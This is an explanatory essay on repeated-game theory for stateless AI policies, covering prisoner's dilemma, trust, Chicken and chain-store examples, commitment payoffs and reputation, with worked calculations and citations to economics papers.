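A fixed policy can also cost both sides money when neither wants to exploit the other. Suppose the shop's model and a courier firm's scheduling agent each choose a morning or an afternoon collection every day and can't talk first. If they choose different times, the parcels don't go out and both get 0. Of the two matching outcomes, the shop prefers the morning and the courier prefers the afternoon.

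| | Courier chooses morning | Courier chooses afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop chooses morning** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Shop chooses afternoon** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two players with memory can alternate between morning and afternoon collections, and each then averages 1.5. A stateless model cannot take turns, because it has no record of whose turn it was yesterday. If the model and the courier each choose with 50/50 odds, they match in the morning a quarter of the time and in the afternoon a quarter of the time, and each averages 0.75. This is the highest equal payoff that independent odds can give. Payoffs are equal only when morning and afternoon matches are equally frequent, and each side then gets 3p(1 − p), where *p* is the model's chance of choosing the morning. This is largest at p = 1/2.

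The courier's records don't solve the problem, because the courier knows what the model did on every previous day but today's choice is a fresh draw. Its best response to a 50/50 policy is to choose the afternoon every day, which gives the courier an average of 1 a day and the shop 0.5. If the shop instead chose the morning every day, the courier would follow. They would always match, but the shop would get 2 a day and the courier 1 for as long as the policy lasted.

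If the instance can see the date, it and the courier can take turns again. The policy becomes "morning on odd dates, afternoon on even dates", and the courier can work out the rule from a week or two of records. Each side does best each day by matching the other, so neither needs to threaten anything. The 31st of one month and the 1st of the next are both odd, which breaks the alternation, but counting days from a fixed starting date avoids this.

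Using the date works here only because the courier comes every day. If the courier could choose when to come, it would come only on even dates and get 2 each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, using the date doesn't help, because whatever the policy's odds of cooperating on a given day, the customer gets at least 1 more by defecting that day than by cooperating.

### When the policy itself learns

A developer can retrain a policy that keeps losing. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which both players learn but only one has memory. Player X remembers Player Y's last move and can respond differently to each possible move. Player Y has no memory, so it plays the same odds whatever happened in the previous round. Both adjust their strategies continuously through *replicator dynamics*, a learning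 rule that gradually shifts a player towards actions with a higher payoff than its current average.

Because Y's move never depends on the past, X's payoff depends only on Y's odds and X's average odds, as derived above. X's memory therefore gives it no direct advantage against any particular set of odds. But the memory changes how Y's payoff responds when Y changes its odds, and Y learns from that response.

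In matching pennies, suppose X wins when the coins match, and plays heads 80% of the time after Y's heads and 20% of the time after Y's tails. If Y plays heads with probability *y*, X plays heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6y on average, and X's average payoff is 0.6(2y − 1)². This is 0 when Y plays 50/50 and positive otherwise, so Y always gains by moving closer to 50/50. If X instead plays heads 56% of the time whatever Y did, Y's best response is to play tails every time, which overshoots 50/50. X then switches to tails, Y switches to heads, and so on. In matching pennies without memory, replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium in this way and never reach it.

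Fujimoto and colleagues prove two theorems about the version with memory. The first is that the distance from equilibrium shrinks whenever X's responses exploit Y, in a sense that they define precisely. They measure this distance by adding up how far Y's odds, and X's odds after each of Y's possible moves, are from their equilibrium values. In matching pennies, exploiting Y means playing heads more often after Y's heads than after Y's tails. The second theorem is that a measure of how exploitative X's responses are never falls, and rises as long as Y is away from equilibrium. Together, the theorems suggest that X first learns to exploit Y, and the exploitation then pushes Y to the equilibrium odds, where X can no longer exploit it.

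For matching pennies, they prove that Y ends up at 50/50 from any starting point. For other zero-sum games, they have only experiments. They tested three versions of a game with four actions per player, and Y converged to an equilibrium in two of them. In the third, where the only equilibrium leaves some actions unused, X converged but Y did not. They call it "a conjecture" that the learning converges in zero-sum games in general. Their earlier paper, *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), allowed memories of any length as long as one player's was longer, but analysed only behaviour near the equilibrium.

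The theorems apply only to games of pure conflict, so they give no reason to expect that learning would protect a policy in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game. They also assume that Y adjusts constantly, while a deployed policy stays the same until the next release or change of instructions. Until then, the customer has no reason to use the reactive strategy, because against a model frozen at 60/40 it would win her 0.024 a round, while playing heads every time would win her 0.2. If she plays once a day and the next release is 90 days away, the model will lose 18 to her before anyone corrects its odds.

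## Checking whether cooperation can last

In the prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart who defects does well against any fixed odds of cooperating, but the shop can choose its odds based on how it expects her to act. Cooperation lasts only if neither side wants to change its strategy, given the strategy it expects from the other. Whether a stateless policy and a record-keeping counterpart can reach such an equilibrium depends on the game and, in the trust game, on which role the model plays.

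### Why the prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual defection

If the shop cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, the customer's best response is to defect in every round, whatever the value of *p* and even if the shop has never defected. Against a customer who always defects, the shop averages 1 − *p* per round, which is highest at *p* = 0. The shop's best fixed policy is therefore also to defect every time, so cooperation cannot last.

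Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives each side a payoff of 1 per round. The proof doesn't use the discount factor, so patience can't sustain cooperation here as it can in the folk theorem.

The result changes if the customer must play grim trigger, for example because she buys through a purchasing program that can play nothing else. With d at 0.9, the shop then faces the same choice as a player with memory, earning 3 a round if it always cooperates or 1.4 if it always defects. The table adds policies that cooperate some of the time.

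| Policy's chance of cooperating | Shop's average payoff against grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 1.4 |

Even a 1% chance of defecting lowers the shop's payoff by 0.23 a round, because the program never cooperates again after a defection. Cooperating half the time is worse than always defecting, because the policy keeps cooperating at times after the program has stopped.

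So a stateless policy can have good reason to cooperate, because the customer keeps records and can punish the shop for cheating. But nothing restrains the customer, because the shop's policy cannot tell whether she has cheated. If she were free to choose, she would not stick to grim trigger against a policy that always cooperates, because it gives her 3 a round and defecting gives her 5. She would be better off bound to grim trigger, but only if the shop knew she was bound, since the alternative is mutual defection at 1 a round.

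*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses a similar imbalance, in which one long-run player meets a succession of opponents who each play once. Everyone sees all past play, but the short-run players have no stake in what happens next. The customer does have a stake in the future, but she behaves like a short-run player because nothing she does today affects a later round. The shop is like the long-run player, since others watch its conduct and can respond to it later. Fudenberg and colleagues find that in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, the short-run players cheat in every round, so the long-run player does too. The same happens when the short-run players move second.

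Cooperation can last when the short-run players move first, because the long-run player can then punish a cheat within the same round, and its own stake in later rounds keeps it from cheating. A stateless model could punish within the round. If the customer had to move first and the instance could see her move, it could respond in kind before the session ended, so she would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In the support chat, however, the instance sees her claim but not whether the claim is honest. Keeping the model itself from cheating is harder. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and colleagues describe, players cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated before, so the long-run player has to know whether it has defected in the past. A stateless model does not know this, which matters in the trust game.

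### A model that has to trust

When the instance decides whether to refund a customer on her word, the model is the truster, and the customer does best by exploiting every refund. The shop then loses 1 per refund, so its best fixed policy is never to refund on her word.

In equilibrium, a stateless truster therefore never trusts, so each side gets 0 instead of 1. The shop can still ask for photographs, but it is then relying on checks within the session instead of trust, and those checks are only as reliable as the photographs.

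### A model that others have to trust

The roles reverse when the counterpart relies on the model's work. Suppose a law firm can send a document each morning to a translation service that runs on a stateless model. An instance can translate carefully, or quickly and carelessly, which saves the service's owner some computing costs. The firm learns the quality afterwards and records it. The payoffs are those of the trust game, with the firm as truster and the service as trustee.

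The side that keeps records is now the side that needs to punish, so a trigger strategy looks promising. Suppose the firm sends work until it receives one careless translation, and then never sends any again. With d at 0.9, well above this game's threshold of 1/3, the service does best by always being careful and the firm does best by continuing to send documents, as long as no instance makes a careless mistake.

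The firm's threat to stop sending documents is not credible, however. If the instance in round five does careless work, the instance in round six will still be careful, because the policy hasn't changed. The firm gets 1 if it sends the next document and 0 if it doesn't, so it sends the document. If the service's owner foresees this, the owner has no reason to make the service work carefully, because careless work won't lose the firm's business.

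Two players with memory can fix this problem by both changing their conduct after a lapse. The trustee exploits any further trust, so the truster is right to refuse. The same approach makes grim trigger credible in the prisoner's dilemma. But the instance in round six cannot do its part, because it has no way of knowing what happened in round five.

### An equilibrium with randomised trust

The firm will carry out a punishment only if doing so doesn't lower its payoff. This is true if the policy honours trust exactly half the time. Sending a document then gives the firm 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average, the same as not sending one. The firm is indifferent, so after any history it can send a document with any probability, including one that makes the service indifferent too.

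Suppose the firm always sends a document after a careful translation or after a day when it sent nothing. After a careless translation, it sends the next document with probability *r*. We can find *r* by comparing what the service gets from careful and careless work when a document arrives.

- If the service always does careful work, it gets 1 every day, for an average of 1.
- If it does careless work today, it gets 1.5 today. Tomorrow a document arrives with probability *r*, and the service is back to an average of 1. With probability 1 − r nothing arrives, so it gets 0 for a day before full trust returns, an average of 0.9. From tomorrow on it therefore averages r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 + 0.1r.

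If today has weight 0.1 and the future has weight 0.9, careless work is worth 0.15 + 0.9(0.9 + 0.1r) = 0.96 + 0.09r. This equals 1 when r = 4/9, or about 0.444.

| Service's choice when a document arrives | Payoff today | Average from tomorrow on | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 |
| Careless work | 1.5 | 0.944 | 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1 |

Both sides are now indifferent, so neither gains by changing its strategy after any history. The model needs no memory, because it honours trust with the same probability every time, and the firm needs to remember only the previous day's outcome.

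For other discount factors, r is 1 − 1/(2d), so the construction works only if d is at least 1/2. Grim trigger needed d to be only 1/3, but its punishment is permanent, while this one lasts at most a day at a time. The value 0.444 depends on the firm treating a day without work as a fresh start. If the firm stayed wary until the next careful translation, it would have to send documents with probability 0.63 after a careless one, because each punishment could last longer.

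The firm sends a document on about 78% of days in the long run, and half of those come back badly translated. Its gains and losses cancel out, so it would do equally well by never using the service. The service averages a payoff of 1 a round, the same as if it always did careful work. Randomised trust therefore keeps the relationship going but yields half the joint payoff that reliable work would.

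The service doesn't profit from its careless days either. If the firm sent a document every day and the service honoured trust half the time, the service would average 1.25, but the firm's caution after each careless translation takes away the extra 0.25. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a long-run player has to randomise and others see its actions but not its odds, it can never average more than the worst action in its mixture would give it. In their example, the player could average 3 by mixing two actions equally if opponents observed the odds. When opponents see only the actions, no equilibrium gives the player more than 2, however heavily it weights the future. The loss disappears only in the limiting case where the player doesn't discount at all.

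One feature of the equilibrium is hard to defend. The firm always sends a document after a careful translation and often holds back after a careless one, even though it knows that the odds of careful work tomorrow are 50% either way. It has no reason of its own to treat the two cases differently. The equilibrium requires it to do so only to keep the service indifferent between careful and careless work.

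### The chain-store example

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, ask whether equilibria of this kind would survive in practice. Their example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor each period. The competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the store either fights it with a price war or accommodates it.

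| | Entrant's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, store fights | 0 | −c |
| Entrant enters, store accommodates | 2 | 0 |

The store remembers everything and cares about the future. Each entrant plays once and sees only what happened in the previous period. The entrant moves first and the store second, whereas in the translation service case the player with the records moved first.

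If the game is played once, the store accommodates because 0 is better than −c, so the entrant enters. To keep entrants out, the store needs a reputation for fighting. Suppose entrants enter only if the store accommodated in the previous period. If the store is patient enough, with d above c/(1 + c), its best response is to fight every entrant, whatever happened before. But if the store always fights, an entrant should stay out even after seeing it accommodate. The entrants' rule is not a best response, so the trigger fails for the same reason as the law firm's.

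*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, shows the same failure from the store's side. The entrants' rule makes sense only if a store that has accommodated once will do so again. But such a store would do better to fight the next entrant, because one fight restores its reputation. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, fighting is worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 and accommodating again is worth 0.

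Randomised strategies work here as they did in the trust game. The store fights half the time, so an entrant gets 1 on average by entering and 1 by staying out. Entrants come in with probability *p* after the store has fought or nobody has entered, and with a higher probability *q* after it has accommodated. The store is indifferent when

q − p = c / [d(1 + c)]

With c = 1 and d = 0.9, the gap is 0.556. If p is 0, nobody ever enters. An entrant that saw the store accommodate would still stay out with probability 0.444, the same figure as the law firm's. The two match because both gaps equal 1/(2d) when c = 1.

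Bhaskar and colleagues then test whether these equilibria are purifiable. They add a small random bonus to the entrant's payoff for staying out, and another to the store's payoff for fighting. The bonuses are independent across players and periods, and each player sees only its own, just before it moves.

1. The next entrant will see only the current period. Whatever happened earlier therefore has no effect on what the store can expect from fighting or accommodating now.
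2. With the bonus, the store has a single best action except in a case of probability zero, where the bonus exactly balances the two. It has no ties left to break by looking at the past, so its odds of fighting are the same after every history.
3. The current entrant therefore faces the same odds of a fight whether the store fought or accommodated last time. The entrant also has a single best action, which depends only on its own bonus. So it enters with the same probability in both cases.
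4. Since fighting no longer deters anyone, the store always accommodates once the bonuses are small enough, and entrants always come in.

Even arbitrarily small bonuses eliminate the randomised equilibria. Only the outcome of the one-shot game remains, repeated in every period.

In the translation example, random variation in the firm's payoff alone is enough to end cooperation, because the stateless policy already has the same odds of being careful after every history. Suppose an in-house translator sometimes has spare time, so that not sending the document is worth an extra amount between 0 and 0.02, which varies from day to day. If the policy honours trust with probability *h*, the firm sends the document whenever 2*h* − 1 exceeds that day's amount. At *h* = 0.505, with every amount equally likely, the firm sends it on half of all days, whether earlier translations were careful or careless.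 A careless job therefore gains the service 0.5 today without reducing its later business, so every instance should be careless and the firm should stop sending documents.

### The general theorem and what it covers

Bhaskar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which only one player moves at a time, and every player except possibly one has a limited lifespan and cannot observe events far enough in the past. Under these conditions, every purifiable equilibrium is *Markov*, which means that behaviour depends only on the current state of the game and possibly the date, not on past conduct that no longer affects anyone's payoffs. Purifiability is a lenient test, since an equilibrium need only survive some form of small, independent shocks, but equilibria that reward and punish such past conduct still fail it.

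The proof works backwards from the last session in which a given past session is visible. Suppose a model can see its last ten sessions with a customer. The instance in session 11 is then the last that can see session 1. No later instance can react to session 1, and a small shock to payoffs gives the session 11 instance a single best action, so it ignores session 1. The instance in session 10 can predict this, so it ignores session 1 too, and the argument continues back to session 2. A rule that punishes conduct in session 1 would need someone to keep reacting to it for ever.

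Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, first made this argument for a model of pensions, in which each young generation decides how much to give to the old. When people know too little about the past, only randomised strategies can sustain transfers. Small shocks to people's preferences eliminate those equilibria, leaving only the outcome in which nobody gives anything. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, similarly finds that cooperation fails in certain classes of games when newcomers see only recent events.

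The theorem applies even if the developer has trained all of a model's instances to serve the shop's long-run interest. Its short-lived players may value what their successors receive, as parents do with their children, or as an owner who plans to sell a firm cares about the future profits that determine its price. An instance that cares about next month's profits but cannot see last month's sessions is one of these players. Caring about the future doesn't help cooperation last when the next player cannot find out what the current one reacted to.

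A longer memory doesn't help either if the policy doesn't use it. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) proves the same result for players who could see the whole past but whose strategies look back only a fixed number of periods. The result allows at most one player to use a longer history. By contrast, if the entrants in the chain-store example remembered everything, the randomised equilibrium would survive small shocks, even though its strategies use only the previous period. In the perturbed game, entrants could use their longer memories to decide when to enter.

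The theorem also does not cover communication between players and their successors, which Bhaskar and colleagues exclude from their model. They point out that even if each player could pass information to its successor, there would be an equilibrium in which nobody did. They conjecture that an owner selling a firm would report whichever history made the firm look most valuable.

### Where the theorem stops

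A Markov equilibrium can involve cooperation if the other side's last action is part of the current state. Suppose two firms take turns setting prices, and each price holds until that firm's next turn. A stateless instance that sees the rival's current price can respond to it without any record of earlier sessions. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example with two degrees of cooperation and one way of defecting, in which mutual cooperation at the higher level yields 11, defecting against a cooperator yields 20, and mutual defection yields 0. If each player copies the other's current action, this is an equilibrium for discount factors between 1/2 and 20/31. Below this range, defecting is too tempting. Above it, the threat to copy a defection is no longer credible, because a player facing a defector would rather lose 20 for one turn to restart cooperation.

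The theorem also requires that what players observe in a period depend only on that period's action. Bhaskar and colleagues show that cooperation can survive without this condition, using a chain of players who each move once. A player can pay 1 to help, and gets 2 if the next player helps. Each player sees how many of the previous two players helped, but not which ones. Suppose everyone helps if the count is 2 and refuses otherwise. A player who sees a 2 gets 1 by helping and 0 by refusing. A player who sees a 1 cannot tell which of the two refused. If it was more likely the previous player, refusing is strictly better, because the next player would probably see a 1 and refuse even if this player helped. Everyone helps, and the equilibrium survives small shocks because nobody is indifferent. Players would know more if they could see the two moves separately, but the theorem would then apply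 and cooperation would unravel.

The theorem also requires that players move one at a time. Bhaskar and colleagues change the chain-store game so that the entrant and the store choose simultaneously, and the store gains an extra *z* if it prepares to accommodate when nobody enters. Entrants still see only the previous period. If the entrant stayed out and the store chose "fight" last period, both repeat those moves. Otherwise, the entrant enters and the store accommodates. If (1 − d)z is less than d, the store strictly prefers to follow this rule, so the equilibrium survives small shocks. The store can no longer repair its reputation with a single fight, as it could in the sequential game. The rule depends on what both players did, so fighting an entrant who came in still leads to "enter" and "accommodate" in the next period.

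The theorem therefore does not cover the standard prisoner's dilemma, where both players move at the same time. The proof for a stateless policy does cover it, because an instance sees nothing of earlier rounds. If both players could see just the last round, each could cooperate when both had cooperated in that round and defect otherwise. When d is above 1/2, this is an equilibrium in which neither player is ever indifferent between cooperating and defecting, because a single defection leads to permanent defection.

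The assumption that matters most for AI models is that shocks are independent from one period to the next. For the store, this means that an unusually good reason to fight today doesn't change the odds of having one tomorrow. The argument against the law firm's trigger relies on a similar assumption, that a careless translation is one instance's slip. But all instances share the same weights and instructions, so if the carelessness came from a flaw in the weights, tomorrow's instance has that flaw too. A firm that already knows the policy's odds of a careless translation learns nothing from one, but a firm that is unsure of them may learn that the service is less careful than it thought. That would give it a reason of its own to stop sending documents, which would make its threat to stop credible after all.

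## Choosing the fixed policy in advance

A firm can learn from its own records how likely a translation service is to work carefully. The service's owner can therefore choose the policy once, before the first document arrives, and expect the firm to respond to it. The *commitment payoff*, or Stackelberg payoff, is the most a player can get by fixing a strategy that the other side learns and then responds to in its own interest. Unlike in an equilibrium, only the counterpart has to respond well, and the model keeps to its policy even when another action would give a higher payoff in a particular session.

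Finding the commitment payoff means working out the counterpart's best response to each policy the model could have, and what the model then gets. The best response is easier to find when the policy is stateless. *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) proves that in an infinitely repeated game, a player facing a strategy that depends on only the last *k* rounds always has a best response that also depends on only the last *k* rounds. A stateless policy has *k* = 0, so the counterpart has a best response that repeats one action.

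### Commitment payoffs in three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the customer defects against every fixed policy, so the shop's best fixed policy is always to defect, which gives it a commitment payoff of 1. Commitment doesn't help the shop as truster in the trust game either, because its best fixed policy is still never to refund on the customer's word, which gives it a payoff of 0.

Committing to a policy in advance does help when the model is the trustee. If the translation service is careful with probability *h*, the law firm gets 2*h* − 1 on average by sending a document and 0 by not sending one, so it sends every document whenever *h* is above 1/2. The service gets 1.5 − 0.5*h* per document, which falls as *h* rises, so an owner who cares only about the service's payoff wants *h* as low as possible without losing the firm's business. With *h* just over 1/2, the service averages about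 1.25 per document and the firm about 0. If the service were always careful, each would get 1.

*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) gives a formula for the trustee's best commitment in games like this one. If the truster gains *b* when the trustee honours trust and loses *c* when the trustee exploits it, the trustee's best commitment is to honour trust with probability *c*/(*b* + *c*). Here *b* and *c* are both 1, so the probability is 1/2. The service was also careful half the time in the equilibrium with randomised trust, but there the firm became cautious after each careless job, which held the service's average to 1. The firm has no reason to be cautious if it knows the odds are fixed and slightly in its favour.

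The game of Chicken rewards commitment more. Suppose the shop's model and a supplier's software agent haggle over an order every week, and each can yield or hold firm. If both hold firm, the order falls through.

| | Supplier yields | Supplier holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Model yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Model holds firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the model holds firm with probability *x*, the supplier gets 3 − 2*x* by yielding and 4 − 4*x* by holding firm, so it yields when *x* is above 1/2. The model then gets 3 + *x*, which is highest when *x* is 1. A model that never yields therefore gets 4 every week and leaves the supplier with 1. The supplier can record every refusal and complain, but the complaint will not carry over to next week's instance.

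### Gilboa and Samet's blackmail result

Gilboa and Samet found this advantage in a wider class of games. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, the weaker player's finite automaton must be *connected*, meaning that it can get from any of its internal states to any other. They show that the fully rational player has a dominant strategy, one that does best against any connected automaton. In some games the weaker player can use this to "blackmail" the rational player. The weaker player knows that its opponent will end up responding as well as possible to any machine, so it picks the machine whose best response suits it. In Chicken, a one-state machine that always holds firm is enough.

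Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain why the automata have to be connected. The condition excludes "vengeful" strategies, which punish a player forever for one early action. Grim trigger is vengeful because it never leaves its defecting state. A player who doesn't know whether its opponent plays grim trigger or always cooperates has no strategy that is best against both, because it must never defect against grim trigger but should defect from the start against unconditional cooperation. A policy that always takes the same action has one state, so it is connected.

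Blackmail is also possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but the machine needs more states. One such machine cooperates for two rounds, defects in the third and then repeats the cycle, as long as the other player always cooperates. If the other player defects, the machine defects until that player has cooperated three times in a row, and then restarts the cycle. Each of its six states can lead to any other. A player who submits gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2, while the machine averages 3.67. A patient player submits because resisting pays less. The most profitable way to resist is to cooperate once, defect in the second round and then cooperate through the three rounds of punishment, which averages 1.6, and permanent defection averages 1.

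A stateless model can't use this machine, because it can't count to three or detect a defection. It can blackmail an opponent only in games like Chicken, where repeating one action is already a threat.

### When the counterpart doesn't give in

The supplier may also run a stateless model. If neither model ever yields, every order falls through and both sides get 0 until somebody rewrites a policy. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, discuss a game with the same payoffs as the shop and courier's choice of collection times. Each player's commitment payoff is 2, and they can't both get it. Wolitzky suggests that play in such games will resemble a war of attrition, in which each side tries to look committed until one gives up. Two stateless models can't fight a war of attrition because neither knows how long it has lasted, so their developers would have to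 do it for them.

Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, study games in which both players use finite automata. Each player pays a small cost for each state in its automaton and may choose the automaton at random. They prove that nearly the full range of folk theorem payoffs returns. As the cost shrinks to zero, equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its floor, calculated without randomised punishments. When both players have limits, the limits alone no longer determine who gets the larger share.

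The counterpart may also care about fairness. Suppose the law firm loses an extra 0.4 for every point it falls behind the service. A careless translation leaves it 2.5 points behind, so its loss grows from 1 to 2. It then sends documents only if the service is careful more than two thirds of the time, and the service's commitment payoff drops from 1.25 to about 1.17.

The same attitude reverses the result in Chicken. A supplier who yields to a model that never yields gets 1 and is 3 points behind, so it values the outcome at −0.2 and would rather let the order fall through. A supplier with this attitude prefers to hold firm against every fixed policy, so the model does best by yielding every week, for a payoff of 1. Committing the model to never yielding therefore makes sense only if the designer expects the supplier's resentment to be small.

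Some counterparts are honest, but the commitment payoff assumes that all of them exploit whenever they would gain from it. If a share *f* of the shop's customers make only honest claims and the rest always cheat, refunding everyone earns the shop *f* − (1 − *f*) on average, which is better than never refunding if more than half of them are honest. But word may spread that the shop refunds everyone, which would change *f*.

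### Giving weight to the counterpart's payoff

A designer may also care about the counterpart's payoff. A developer that sells the same model to the law firm and the translation service has a stake in both, and many designers would care about a customer's losses for their own sake. We can model the designer as maximising the model's payoff plus *w* times the counterpart's, where *w* = 0 for a purely self-interested designer and *w* = 1 for an impartial one. The counterpart still responds in its own interest. The table lists the model's payoff first.

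| Game and role | Policy when *w* is 0 | Payoffs | Policy changes when *w* exceeds | New policy | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | 1, 1 | 1/4 | Always cooperate | 0, 5 |
| Trust game, as trustee | Honour just over half the time | 1.25, 0 | 1/4 | Always honour | 1, 1 |
| Trust game, as truster | Never trust | 0, 0 | 2/3 | Always trust | −1, 1.5 |
| Chicken | Never yield | 4, 1 | 1/2 | Hold firm just over half the time | 3.5, 2 |

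The trustee's case is the easiest to decide. Raising the service's reliability from just over half to full lowers its payoff by 0.25 per document and raises the firm's by 1, so even a designer who gives the firm's payoff a third as much weight as the service's should make the service fully reliable.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight above 1/4 on the customer's payoff leads to a policy that everyone can exploit, because the customer gains 4 from the shop's cooperation and the shop loses only 1. This calculation counts a cheat's winnings as a benefit like any other. A designer who wants to help customers in general might well refuse to count them, particularly if honest customers pay for the vouchers through higher prices. The shop's best policy against a defector is then to defect.

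In Chicken, even an impartial designer wouldn't choose a model that always yields. The supplier would respond by always holding firm, for a combined payoff of 5. If the model holds firm slightly more than half the time, the supplier always yields and the combined payoff is about 5.5. Always yielding is the better policy only when *w*, the weight the designer puts on the supplier's payoff relative to the model's, is above 1.25.

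### How fast a counterpart learns the policy

The calculations so far assume that the counterpart knows the odds. Suppose instead that the law firm starts with no opinion and wants evidence that the service is careful more than half the time. If the service were careful exactly half the time, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it translates at least a share 1/2 + *ε* of *n* documents carefully would be at most exp(−2*nε*²). This bound falls to 5% at about 1.5/*ε*² documents, which is a simple estimate of how many the firm needs.

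A service that is always careful exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so 6 documents are enough. This estimate is slightly cautious, since a service that is careful half the time would produce five careful translations in a row only 3% of the time. For a service that is careful 60% of the time, the firm needs about 150 documents, and more if it has bad luck early on. At one document a day, a developer that releases a new model every 90 days would change that policy before the firm had established what it was.

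A stateless policy is easy to learn compared with some that have memory. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the other player plays a secret sequence of moves. With *n* states, the sequence can stay hidden for 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, or 1,024 rounds with only 11 states. In matching pennies, the machine has no reward to withhold, and the number of rounds a clever opponent needs to learn to beat it grows far more slowly with the number of states. A stateless policy has no secret sequence, but it is almost as hard to learn when its probabilities are close to the threshold. Telling a probability of 0.51 from 0.5 takes about 15,000 documents, or 41 years at one a day.

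Firms can shorten the wait by pooling their records. If 1,500 firms each contributed ten documents, they would have the 15,000. This works only if the policy treats all the firms alike, and it may not if an instance can see the name on the account.

The firm's uncertainty hurts the service more than the firm. If the true odds of careful work are 0.51, a firm that wrongly gives up loses 0.02 a document, while the service loses about 1.25. A law firm that stops sending documents after an unlucky run also stops learning, because it never receives the careful work that would have corrected its opinion. *The Reputation Trap* (2021) studies a game with this feature. One player decides whether to rely on the other, and gets 0 for staying out, −1 for entering when the other makes no effort, and a positive payoff for entering when the other does. A player who stays out doesn't find out whether the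 other would have made an effort.

Suppose the firm trusts the service at first but gives up for good if careless translations ever outnumber careful ones by three. For *h* above 1/2, the chance that this ever happens is ((1 − *h*)/*h*)³, by the standard gambler's ruin formula.

| Chance of careful work | Service's payoff per document | Documents needed to tell it from 1/2 | Chance that the firm eventually gives up |
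|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 24 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 150 | 30% |
| 0.51 | 1.245 | 15,000 | 89% |

An owner who cares only about the long run should multiply the payoff per document by the chance that the firm stays. At *h* = 0.51 the result is about 0.14. The best choice against this firm is *h* of about 0.77, which gives 1.085. Always being careful gives 1, so the gain from deliberate carelessness is less than a tenth, and it would be smaller against a firm that gave up sooner. For most owners, the gain would not justify the trouble of running a deliberately unreliable service.

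### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

A player who can't prove that it is committed may still get the benefits by acting as if it were. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-run player who meets a succession of opponents. Each opponent plays once, at the same time as the long-run player, and knows everything that happened before. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-run player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. Then in every equilibrium, a patient long-run player gets at least close to the payoff from that commitment.

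The proof, as Wolitzky presents it, limits how many opponents will resist a fixed policy. Suppose the shop's model never yields in Chicken and meets a new supplier each week, and suppliers initially see a 1% chance that it is the kind of model that never yields. A supplier holds firm only if it thinks the model is at least as likely to yield as not. When the model then holds firm, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the next supplier assigns to the never-yielding kind. A 1% probability can double only six times without exceeding 100%, so at most six suppliers ever hold firm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model averages at least 3.77 out of a possible 4. If the initial chance were one in a million, at most 19 suppliers would hold firm.

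The argument requires short-lived opponents. Wolitzky explains that a lasting opponent might suspect the long-run player of holding its action steady only until the opponent gives in, then switching to something worse. Steady behaviour cannot rule this out, because the switch would come only after the opponent gives in.

A stateless model can't set such a trap, because its instances don't know whether the supplier gave in last week and so behave the same whether it did or not. A supplier who knows that the model is stateless can therefore take its past behaviour at face value. Monte (2016), in *Reputation with one-sided monitoring: Ignorance as a commitment device*, analyses two long-run players who are uncertain about each other, only one of whom can observe the history. He proves that if both are patient enough, the player who cannot observe the history can secure a payoff arbitrarily close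 to its commitment payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the commitment payoff is still only 1.

Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result changes when the players move in turn, because different strategies can then look identical. In the trust game, for example, a careful service and a careless one leave the same empty record if the law firm never sends a document. Pei notes that the trustee's lowest equilibrium payoff in a repeated trust game is therefore 0, even if the trusters think the trustee might be committed to honouring trust. A good policy doesn't guarantee the service its first customer, so the owner may have to start the record another way, for example by translating a few documents for free.

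Pei also doubts that real trustees would play the same mixture of good and bad work in every round. When every type of trustee can gain from exploiting trust and can adjust to its history, the equilibria that are best for the trustee involve building a reputation and then exploiting it. A stateless model can't change its behaviour in this way, so a constant mixture is normal for it. Its developer still can, by releasing a careful model, waiting until firms rely on it and then replacing it with a cheaper one. What a firm has learned about the odds of good work therefore applies only until the release is replaced.

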